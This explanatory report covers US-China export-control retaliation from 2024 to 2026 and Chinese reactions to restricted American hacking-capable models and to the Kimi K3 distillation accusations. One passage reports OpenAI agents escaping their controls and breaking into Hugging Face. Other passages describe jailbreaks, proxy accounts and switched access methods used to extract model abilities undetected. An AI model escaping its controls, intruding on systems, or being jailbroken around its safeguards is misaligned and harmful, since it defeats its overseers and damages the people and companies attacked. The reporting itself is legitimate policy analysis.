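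The United States kept its chip rules and funded other sources of the minerals China had withheld. In late 2025 the Pentagon gave $29.9 million towards a plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium from industrial waste, and a company with a conditional award of $80 million began building an antimony mine in Idaho. If these projects succeed, China will have less leverage the next time it threatens to withhold these minerals.

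### Rare earths and the Busan truce

The 2025 controls did far more damage. On 2 April President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. MOFCOM promised countermeasures the next day, and on 4 April it began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets that contain them. VOA (2026) describes the move as part of the escalation that followed the tariff announcement, but the licensing requirement applied to buyers in every country.

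The licence requirement caused shortages even though it was not a ban, because approvals took weeks, manufacturers held small stocks of magnets, and hardly anyone outside China could supply replacements. Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant for about a week in May because it had run short. European and Japanese manufacturers, whose governments had not imposed the tariffs, ran short as well.

On 12 May, in Geneva, the two governments each cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points, and China agreed to suspend the other countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. China was still slow to grant the licences. Washington accused Beijing of breaking the agreement and restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted those restrictions in early July after more talks in London. American officials had usually described technology controls as a matter of national security and not open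 to bargaining, but in this case they lifted one in exchange for magnets.

Beijing used export controls again in the autumn. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies, adding thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. MOFCOM promised "necessary measures", the phrase it had used before the minerals ban. On 9 October it added five more rare earths to the licensing system and claimed control over foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It also said it would decide case by case on exports meant for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. Of the measures in these four episodes, this one came closest to targeting AI development directly. On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff.

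When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan on 30 October, Washington agreed to suspend the ownership rule for a year and to halve a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. Beijing suspended its October controls for a year and, in November, suspended the 2024 minerals ban, but it kept the April licensing system in place.

China's controls "helped pressure Washington to back down", according to *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. They seem to have been only one of the causes. By May the tariffs had sharply reduced trade between the two countries, and American importers wanted them cut whatever happened to magnets. The case for Chinese leverage is stronger in October, when Washington gave up a technology control, the ownership rule, and not just a tariff. But that rule was only a month old, and few companies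 had had time to adjust to it. The rare earth controls got Washington to reverse its newest measures, which is much more than the minerals ban achieved, but the chip controls of 2022 and December 2024 stayed in place.

China has only suspended its minerals ban, not repealed it. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users remain in place. Beijing has since extended the minerals suspension to 27 January 2027, and the rest of the truce runs until 10 January. The suspended ban is an unusually precise threat because it is already clear what it covers and when it could return, and MOFCOM could reinstate it without drafting a new measure.

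### June 2026: the answer to the Pentagon's list

Smaller exchanges continued during the truce. On 8 June 2026, weeks after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the Pentagon added 16 companies to the 1260H list, bringing the total to 188, according to 黃 (2026), in *《中美關係》美國防部更新中國軍事企業清單*. The additions included Alibaba, Baidu and Unitree, which makes humanoid robots. The Pentagon argued that companies such as Alibaba and BYD contributed to China's defence industry because they had links to the country's industry ministry and its system of state ownership.

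MOFCOM waited five days, then on 13 June told Washington to revoke the listings or face "resolute and forceful countermeasures". It set no deadline. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国防部将部分中国企业列入“中国军事企业清单”事答记者问* (2026), is a little firmer than the English in Global Times, using *bijiang* ("will certainly") where the English has "will".

The countermeasures came on 22 June, the first working day after the Dragon Boat Festival (Tao and Qi, 2026, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*). The holiday may partly explain the nine-day wait, as may any hope of an American concession. MOFCOM barred dual-use exports to ten companies, listed in Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). They include the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, the military vehicle maker Oshkosh Defense, and two producers of rare earths, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. As in 2024, MOFCOM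 extended the ban to sellers in other countries.

On the same day, the Ministry of Finance barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, including Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. The ban closely copied the Pentagon's ban on buying from listed companies. It did almost no harm, because Chinese government offices would have bought little from Lockheed Martin anyway and the ministry exempted American-owned businesses operating in China.

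Beijing chose mostly arms companies, whereas the Pentagon had listed makers of consumer technology, cars and medicines. According to Mondaq's *China Imposes Export Control And Government Procurement Restrictions On Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), a law-firm analysis, Beijing may have wanted to avoid a serious escalation, because trade with China in defence goods was already minimal and the American rare earth producers had been working to do without Chinese supplies. The 46 companies included Shield AI, which makes software that flies military drones, but no developers of frontier models. Small drone makers probably had the most to lose, judging by Skydio's search for parts after China sanctioned it in 2024.

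Chinese scholars disagreed slightly about the purpose. Cui Fan, a trade specialist in Beijing, said in China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* (2026) that such a narrow response was meant to make Washington reverse course without escalating. Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences expected it to work as a "deterrence mechanism" that would make Washington hesitate to impose further sanctions. Within six weeks two more American agencies had imposed restrictions on Chinese companies. China's response did not prevent these restrictions, though Washington may have dropped other, undisclosed plans.

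### The package of 5 August 2026

The two agencies were the Department of Homeland Security, which issued its forced-labour listings on 31 July, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. On 28 July the FCC banned imports of new Chinese models of advanced robots and power inverters, which convert electricity from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid.

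By then the FCC had spent nine months restricting Chinese technology, including drones and routers, as well as Chinese laboratories that test electronics for the American market. According to HK01's *特朗普借FCC另闢對華戰場 低調封殺中國產品 中方用五招反擊*, which draws on Reuters, the commission tried to avoid provoking Beijing by banning foreign products of a given type without naming China, then exempting many companies from other countries. American officials told Reuters that the commission could act fairly quietly and that the White House supported it. But Andrew Polk of the research firm Trivium said on the Trivium China Podcast that he had heard parts of the American government were looking for ways to press China without attracting the White House's attention. Given these conflicting accounts, Chinese officials may also have struggled to tell who was behind the policy.

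Beijing answered both agencies on 5 August. It used five measures:

- MOFCOM began reviewing every export of controlled drones, drone parts and related technology to the United States case by case, with no simplified licences.
- It banned dealings with six organisations that it accused of helping Washington enforce sanctions over Xinjiang. They included Applied DNA Sciences, the supply-chain data company Altana and the campaign group Human Rights in China.
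- It banned dealings with Compliance Testing LLC, which it accused of assisting the FCC.
- It opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run foreign software.
- China's certification authority stopped American firms from carrying out follow-up inspections of factories whose goods need China's compulsory safety certificate.

Several of these measures closely match American ones. The FCC had banned new foreign drones in December 2025, and The Business Times' *China hits back at US tech curbs with tighter drone export rules* (2026) notes that Beijing had been tightening controls on its own drone exports since 2023. Beijing also restricted an American testing laboratory after the FCC had moved against Chinese ones. In HK01's *中國五招反制美國對華限制* (2026), Meng Weizhan of Fudan University says the printer investigation mirrors Washington's habit of treating ordinary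 Chinese equipment as a security risk. The investigation was China's first of this kind, and it may also hurt Japanese companies such as Canon and Ricoh, which sell office machines too.

MOFCOM listed a single firm named Compliance Testing, but a translation error made the measure look broader. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* reported that MOFCOM had listed "US compliance testing companies", which would have harmed a whole industry. Cory Combs of Trivium warned listeners about this mistake.

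Trivium also thought it rare for MOFCOM to name the exact American actions it was answering. August differed clearly from December 2024, but less so from June. On 22 June, MOFCOM's formal notice cited only national security and non-proliferation, while its spokesperson tied the measure to the Pentagon's list in a separate statement. In August, MOFCOM wrote the accusation into the sanctions themselves, blaming the FCC by name in the case against Compliance Testing, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). It still justified the drone controls by national security alone. This division makes legal sense because the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law punishes people for helping with foreign sanctions, so an order under it needs a foreign offence, whereas an export control does not.

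None of the five measures responded to the dispute over AI models that had flared up in late July. MOFCOM's statement, in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就对美国联邦通信委员会、美国土安全部系列涉华消极措施实施反制答记者问* (2026), lists telecoms, laboratories, drones, routers, undersea cables, robots, inverters and the forced-labour listings, but does not mention distillation, Chinese models or chips. The closest connection is that Washington had presented the ban on robots and inverters as protecting the American AI supply chain, according to Sing Tao Headline's *中美关系︱商务部推多项措施反制美国 加强无人机对美国出口管制* (2026). Global Times, in its own words rather than the ministry's, included AI and chips among the industries under American pressure.

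MOFCOM left itself room to respond on AI later. It promised "further countermeasures" if Washington insisted on any new restrictions against China, which would include sanctions on a Chinese AI developer. According to UDN's *公布五項措施 陸官媒：對美反制只會更硬*, *Global Times* wrote in an editorial that the next response would only be harder.

The ministry described the package as "generally restrained", and outside analysts agreed. Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought Beijing wanted to impose greater consequences for American restrictions without ending talks before the leaders' meeting in the autumn. Associated Press' *China announces countermeasures against Washington, including controls on drone exports* (2026) noted that Xi was due to visit the United States in September. Kyle Sullivan of the US-China Business Council pointed out that Beijing had much more painful options it had not used. Critical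 minerals are the obvious one. *Global Times* claimed in its editorial that China had penalised only those directly involved in harming Chinese companies. This fairly describes the sanctions on the six organisations and Compliance Testing, but not the drone controls, which affect any American buyer, or the investigation into office equipment.

### How much the warnings gave away

| American measure | Beijing's earlier public response | What China then did | Time from the American measure |
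|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rules, 2 December 2024 | "Necessary measures", 28 November; "firm actions", 2 December | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 day |
| Tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Promise of countermeasures, 3 April | Required licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| Ownership rule, 29 September 2025 | Promise of necessary measures | Extended rare earth controls, including to foreign products | 10 days |
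| Pentagon list, 8 June 2026 | "Resolute and forceful countermeasures", 13 June | Barred dual-use exports to 10 companies and state purchases from 46 | 14 days |
| FCC ban, 28 July, and forced-labour listings, 31 July 2026 | Repeated protests | Tightened drone exports, sanctioned seven organisations, investigated office equipment | 8 and 5 days |

In all five cases, a response soon followed the warning, but the wording was not a reliable guide to the size of the response. MOFCOM promised necessary measures both before a minerals ban that mostly confirmed an existing stoppage and before the most far-reaching export controls China had ever announced. Its harshest language, in June 2026, came before one of the milder responses. Five cases are too few to conclude that stronger language tends to precede weaker action, but they do not support the idea that harsher warnings signal stronger retaliation.

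The strength of China's responses seems to have depended more on how much harm the American measures threatened than on the diplomatic calendar. Several analysts attribute Beijing's restraint in August 2026 to the approaching summit, yet it imposed its October 2025 controls only three weeks before Trump and Xi met in Busan. The ownership rule threatened thousands of Chinese companies with the loss of American technology, while the Pentagon's list mainly threatened reputations, and China responded more strongly to the rule. The December 2024 ban does not fit this pattern, because it did the United States little harm even though the chip rules were severe. Beijing may have overestimated the ban's effect, or it may have wanted to send the incoming Trump administration a message without doing much harm.

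Most of the companies harmed by the retaliation had not caused the dispute. Antimony buyers, car factories and drone makers bore most of the American costs, and Chinese exporters lost sales. The leading American AI developers were largely unaffected, although China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia a week after the chip rules of December 2024. China has less to withhold from a company that sells access to a closed model and does not offer it in China. Any retaliation over AI is therefore likely to fall on another industry, which makes it harder to predict.

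China's export control lists were more useful than its threats for predicting what it would do. Gallium, germanium and antimony were all under licence before MOFCOM banned their export to the United States, and so were drones before August 2026. In December 2024, CSIS warned that tungsten could be next, basing this on China's newly updated list of dual-use goods rather than on an interpretation of "necessary measures". Two months later, after Trump raised tariffs, MOFCOM put tungsten under licence. The lists did not predict every measure, however, since photocopiers were not on any of them in the summer of 2026.

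## Claude Mythos: a restricted American model and China's response

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public, and gave access to a group of mostly American organisations. This was a company's decision, whereas in the retaliation cases of 2024 to 2026 Beijing was responding to American government measures. Chinese officials have since described the model as a danger, but they do not appear to have formally threatened anyone over it. The closest thing to a threat was a Bloomberg report in August, in which unnamed people said that officials were drawing up possible responses against American AI companies.

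### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

Chinese customers had lost access to Anthropic's models well before Mythos. Anthropic already barred companies inside China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from its commercial services, and on 5 September 2025 it extended the ban to any company, wherever it was based, in which owners from those countries held more than 50 per cent. Experts considered this the first public ban of its kind by a major American AI company, according to *Anthropic擴大限制華企用旗下AI* (2025) in the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao (明報).

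Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and work with the intelligence services. A foreign subsidiary could use Claude to build products that ended up serving the Chinese military, or distil it to compete with American companies. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an executive told the Financial Times the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". This lost revenue is an instalment cost, as was the revenue Anthropic lost by delaying Claude.

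Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry replied that he did not know the details and that China had always opposed turning technology and trade into political weapons. He made no demands or threats. Beijing reacted far more strongly to the US Commerce Department's ownership rule, which came 24 days later and had almost the same threshold. The Commerce rule was much larger in scale, cutting thousands of companies off from many kinds of technology, while Anthropic's ban cut them off from one supplier. Beijing could also bargain with Washington over a rule, but had little leverage over Anthropic.

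### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its skill at hacking comes from its skill at writing and reasoning about code. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw had gone undetected for 16 years in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the system on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this work without human guidance.

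Attackers can break in through a flaw if they find it before defenders find and repair it. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to have similar models soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model and eventually to release models of this class widely.

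The first users were 11 partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, though it did not name them in its announcement, and offered up to $100 million in free usage. None of the named partners was Chinese, and most other countries were also unrepresented. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, was not included either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* called that omission conspicuous.

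China still benefited from the project, because Linux and FFmpeg are open source and Chinese companies can install the repairs like anyone else. But the partners had little reason to check software that only Chinese banks, power companies or ministries use. Those organisations would face attackers with better tools, without equivalent help in finding their flaws.

### What outside testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently. It began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at them.

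The harder test was a simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, though it got stuck on the ordinary computers before reaching the industrial ones.

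The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had few defensive tools and no staff trying to stop the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not tell from its results whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, which is the more important question for Chinese officials worried about critical infrastructure.

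The result on industrial systems was soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos had completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though it was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made a single jump.

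Within a month, a second American company, OpenAI, had built a model like Mythos and was also choosing who could use it. OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber, its specialised hacking model, to defenders on 7 May as a "limited preview", according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that this model beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, and that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models.

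### How a safety measure can alarm a rival

To justify withholding a model, a developer has to explain what is dangerous about it. Anthropic wrote its detailed explanation for software companies and regulators, but Chinese intelligence officers could read it as a description of what American hackers might soon be able to do to Chinese networks.

The restriction also made Anthropic's description of the model's offensive capability easier to believe. Companies often exaggerate what their products can do, but they rarely refuse to sell them, and Anthropic was giving up revenue by keeping Mythos off the market. It gave up less than it appeared to, because partners would pay for the model once their free usage ran out, and a reputation for building something too powerful to release may attract customers to a company's other products. Still, the British results supported Anthropic's claims.

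A limited release also shows who has been given access. A British government institute could test Mythos, while Chinese officials had to rely on what Anthropic and the British chose to publish. If the model had been open-weight, Chinese officials could have tested it on their own software. Without access, a cautious official would probably assume the model was at least as dangerous as Anthropic described.

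Officials in Beijing who saw Mythos as part of an American policy of containment could find support in Anthropic's own statements. In its announcement, the company named China among the states whose hackers had threatened critical infrastructure, and gave the model's abilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. It also disclosed that it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive" abilities with American officials. In May Anthropic published a paper on competition with China that uses the term "export controls" 16 times, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*.

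They would have had more trouble showing that the company acted for the government. By August Washington had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology because the company insisted on extra safeguards for military uses, and Anthropic was challenging the ban in court. Anthropic and the government had also clashed over who could use its newest models. The Hacker News' *AI Safety* reports that on 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted users, without those safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing either one to foreigners anywhere in the world. The company disabled both until it reached a settlement with the administration.

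The reason for that order is disputed. AInauten's *Bericht*, summarising a report by Semafor, attributes it partly to White House fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The White House has not confirmed this. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, publicly blamed "jailbreaks", ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic rejected that explanation and told Semafor that officials had not raised China in their discussions. Chinese analysts could take the episode as proof that Washington does not control Anthropic, or could equally conclude that Washington now treats the company's models as strategic goods and can decide overnight who receives them.

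### Beijing's first reactions

Chinese officials revealed little about their reaction in the spring. On 15 April, eight days after Mythos was announced, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published a long essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal. Chen listed the great-power contest over technology among six threats to China, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). The essay's concern with AI was mainly military. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) treated the use of AI in war as its main point, and Trivium thought the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had frightened Beijing. A long essay for such a journal was probably also in preparation before 7 April, so the timing is weak evidence that Chen was reacting to Mythos.

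On 24 April the Foreign Ministry told Washington to stop "technological coercion", as CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026) reported. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun was answering a question about American accusations that Chinese laboratories had stolen intellectual property, so this statement was not about Mythos either. He called the accusations "utterly groundless".

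The Chinese security industry was much blunter. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China must develop its own, according to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. Zhou had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, since his company sells protection against hackers. 360 later presented two models, one to find flaws and one to automate defence, and Zhou described the first as the "Chinese Mythos". According to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*, 360 claimed a total of 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105, or about 3 per cent. Zhou conceded that the "Chinese Mythos" was 20 to 30 per cent less capable than the American models.

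360's effort shows that Beijing could respond to Mythos without threatening anyone, by having a Chinese equivalent built. A threat could at most have persuaded an American company to withdraw a model whose abilities its competitors were already matching. A Chinese equivalent would help defenders in China, and its developers would not need American permission to build it. It would also help Chinese hackers attack more effectively, so American officials have as much reason to worry about it as Chinese officials have to worry about Mythos.

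### Bloomberg's report on possible responses

The first detailed account of official Chinese thinking came in early August, in a Bloomberg report published by The Business Times as *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. "People familiar with the matter" said that officials in Beijing feared someone could use Mythos and similar models as an offensive weapon, and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The report did not say whether anyone in Beijing had formally asked the company for access.

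The same people said that Beijing was not preparing immediate action against Anthropic or any other American AI developer, but that officials were drawing up possible responses in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. China could impose sanctions or add American AI companies to one of its lists of restricted entities. The Foreign Ministry referred Bloomberg's questions to "the relevant authorities", and the Commerce Ministry did not reply.

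In this account, American sanctions on a Chinese developer would have met the condition for retaliation, but the release of a model even stronger than Mythos would not, although the fear was about Mythos. Washington was threatening such sanctions over distillation, and MOFCOM had promised "all necessary measures" in response the week before.

The anonymous account was more informative than that official phrase but committed Beijing to less. It specified a trigger and two tools. But no ministry had said any of it, and few people in China would have read it, so Beijing would have faced almost no political penalty at home for backing down. If Beijing meant it as a threat, American officials had little reason to believe it.

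China's tools for retaliation were also weak. Bloomberg expected sanctions to have little immediate commercial effect on Anthropic, which does not operate in China. Some of Anthropic's partners, especially Apple, are more exposed. But action against Apple would endanger Chinese factory jobs, and Bloomberg's sources did not suggest that officials were considering it.

### A message or a leak

The timing gives some reason to suspect that Beijing wanted the story published. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) was already discussing it on 4 August, about seven weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump on 24 September. The two governments expected to hold talks on AI before then, and Bloomberg's sources said China wanted a "win-win" outcome. The account combined a warning against sanctioning Chinese developers with an assurance that China would not act first, roughly the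 threat and promise that deterrence needs. The complaint about access could also have been an opening request for the talks. A foreign news agency's report would reach American officials and investors without requiring a Chinese ministry to defend it.

The account also reads like an ordinary leak. Ministries prepare options for many things that never happen, and someone who had heard about the work could have mentioned it to a reporter without being told to. The "people familiar with the matter" may have been scholars or executives whom officials had consulted, rather than officials themselves. The main news in the story was also that Beijing was anxious, and a government that wants to deter a rival does not usually admit how much it fears the rival's weapon.

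Beijing also had a better channel for a deliberate hint in Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Bloomberg noted that the account often signals official thinking. The previous week, it had proposed a tiered system in which access to future AI models would depend on how powerful and risky they were. That is closer to a proposal for joint rules than to a threat. Vice-Premier He Lifeng had also raised "serious concern" about American trade restrictions in a call with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, but neither side's summary mentioned AI.

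On this evidence, a leak seems somewhat more likely than a planned message. If it was a leak, the report would be more useful to American officials, because a source who was not trying to influence them had less reason to exaggerate. It would still show only that Chinese officials were working on options, not that Xi had decided to use one.

MOFCOM's package of 5 August did not target American AI developers. This is consistent with the account given by Bloomberg's sources but does little to test it. Washington had then only talked about punishing Chinese developers for distillation, so the condition the sources described had not clearly been met.

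### Chen Yixin names the models

On 13 September Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese minister, publicly named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. Chen gave the models' names in Chinese and English, and wrote that they marked a new stage in which AI made it much more efficient to find flaws and build malicious software. Chen said this posed serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure and called for a "comprehensive AI security barrier". Stan (2026) pointed out in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen gave no example of an attack.

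Chen placed the American models under the second of six risks. The first was political, and Chen warned that hostile forces could use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn Chinese people against the system. The third was espionage, and Chen complained that careless Chinese users were putting sensitive information into foreign AI products. The fourth was that countries leading in AI were using entity lists, technology controls and closed models to hold others back, according to the Chinese text in 經濟通's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026).

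Chen's third complaint, that Chinese users send data to foreign models, is in tension with the fourth, that American companies keep their models closed. Supervised access for Chinese security teams might address both, but ordinary commercial access to Claude would make the data problem worse. If the officials in Bloomberg's report wanted access to Mythos, they probably wanted it for specialists defending Chinese networks and not for the public.

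The objection to closed models has some practical support. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped their controls broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the break-in after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, according to a Reuters report on NDTV. The American models' safeguards, which were meant to stop attackers, had hindered the company's analysis. The same report noted that there is little oversight of open-weight models, which attackers can also use.

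Chen's remedies, reported in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), were almost entirely domestic. They included closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks, faster legislation, and more research into chips and software. Chen opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers" in general terms but proposed no countermeasure against the United States or either company.

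*China Daily*, a state newspaper that publishes for foreigners, left out the names of the American models. Its English version says only that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses and that some countries and organisations can now carry out sophisticated attacks. It would be odd to soften the passage there if Beijing had meant it as a warning to Washington. The editors may have wanted to avoid trouble before the summit or thought the names unimportant. Either way, the sharper wording appeared in a Chinese journal for officials who regulate the internet. A minister who wants stronger reviews and a new monitoring system has good reason to show those officials a frightening foreign example.

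Chen's article appeared the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and foreign reporters connected the two. *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg article in The Business Times, found no sign of coordination, and Chen did not mention Amodei's proposal. Chen's article ran in the journal's eighth issue of 2026, so he had probably finished it before Amodei published the proposal.

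### Later models and the December disclosures

Chen's article is also the clearest official Chinese reaction to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model of the same class that came out a month after Mythos Preview. Anthropic has continued to release successors to Mythos Preview. On 6 October it opened a wider programme with three levels of access, through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Beijing does not appear to have made a formal threat over any of these releases. Each one widens access to the technology slightly, but mainly for people outside China.

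In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to weaknesses that their models had helped to find in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and bank transfers. The companies had told the American government what they found. Beijing does not appear to have issued a threat over this by that date, though it had had little time to respond. The disclosure gives it a stronger reason for alarm than Project Glasswing did in April, when Anthropic's partners were repairing common software and Chinese users could install the repairs. When a weakness in cryptography is unpublished, Chinese officials know that Washington can tell which Chinese systems are vulnerable while they cannot.

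## Kimi K3 and the threats over distillation

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download. It alarmed American officials, three months after Chinese officials had worried about Mythos, an American model they could not use. Washington accused Moonshot of copying Claude and threatened sanctions, and within five days MOFCOM replied with a threat of its own. By early December neither government appeared to have carried out its threat over distillation, though Washington had penalised Chinese AI companies on other grounds.

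### A cheap model near the top

Moonshot published all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's parameters. In *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, Singh attributes the attention the model received to its strong performance at a lower price than many competitors. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for only weeks, but its release set off a fall in American technology shares, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, much as DeepSeek's had in January 2025.

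American businesses were already using Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, Chinese ones had accounted for at least 30 per cent of business use every week since February, Singh reports. Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, after a final funding round at a reported valuation of about $50 billion, so American sanctions could make it lose investors as well as chips. Anthropic and OpenAI were planning share sales too, and stood to lose from a cheap rival.

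The White House had complained about distillation before K3 existed. On 23 April its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. The groups used proxy accounts to hide and jailbreaks to extract the models' abilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare doubted that the memo's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

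### What the evidence on distillation can prove

On 22 July Kratsios said the government had information indicating that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models and switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. The Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House (Stan, 2026).

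News reports of the accusation include no data that outsiders could check. The most specific public figure came from Anthropic, which said in February that it had linked more than 3.4 million interactions with Claude to Moonshot. It said the interactions came from hundreds of fraudulent accounts and focused on skills such as reasoning, coding and using software tools. Lawfare reported that Anthropic attributed 16 million interactions to Chinese laboratories in total, which makes Moonshot's share about a fifth.

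If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, the February figure shows that Moonshot had sent earlier versions of Claude a large number of questions. It cannot show that Moonshot distilled Fable 5, which Anthropic did not release until 9 June. Anthropic can count the questions and infer the sender's purpose from their pattern, but it cannot see what the sender did with the answers. Only Moonshot's training records could establish how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

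Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That claim doesn't rule out that the company also trained on Claude's answers. Moonshot could have done both, in which case the disagreement would be about how much each contributed.

MOFCOM argued that leading Chinese and American models were released too close together for copying to explain Chinese progress. K3 came out only about five weeks after Fable, and Anthropic withdrew Fable for a time after the Commerce Department's licensing order. Moonshot could hardly have used Fable for pretraining, the long and expensive stage that gives a model its basic abilities. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that data from other models matters most in post-training, the shorter stage in which developers refine the model (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay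 flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). The timing makes it unlikely that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, but Moonshot would have had time to use Fable's answers in post-training.

More evidence emerged in the autumn. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies compete with Moonshot, so a report about Z.AI, another of the accused developers, may be stronger evidence. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Z.AI's plans, who said its next flagship model was late partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. If that is right, at least one leading Chinese developer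 had been relying on American models' answers. The same report attributes Moonshot's possible delays to a shortage of computing power.

### Two threats in five days

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened penalties in a post on X the same day Kratsios made his accusation. MOFCOM replied on 27 July, when a reporter asked about the American statements.

| | Bessent, 22 July | MOFCOM, 27 July |
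|---|---|---|
| Promise | Sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" | "All necessary measures" |
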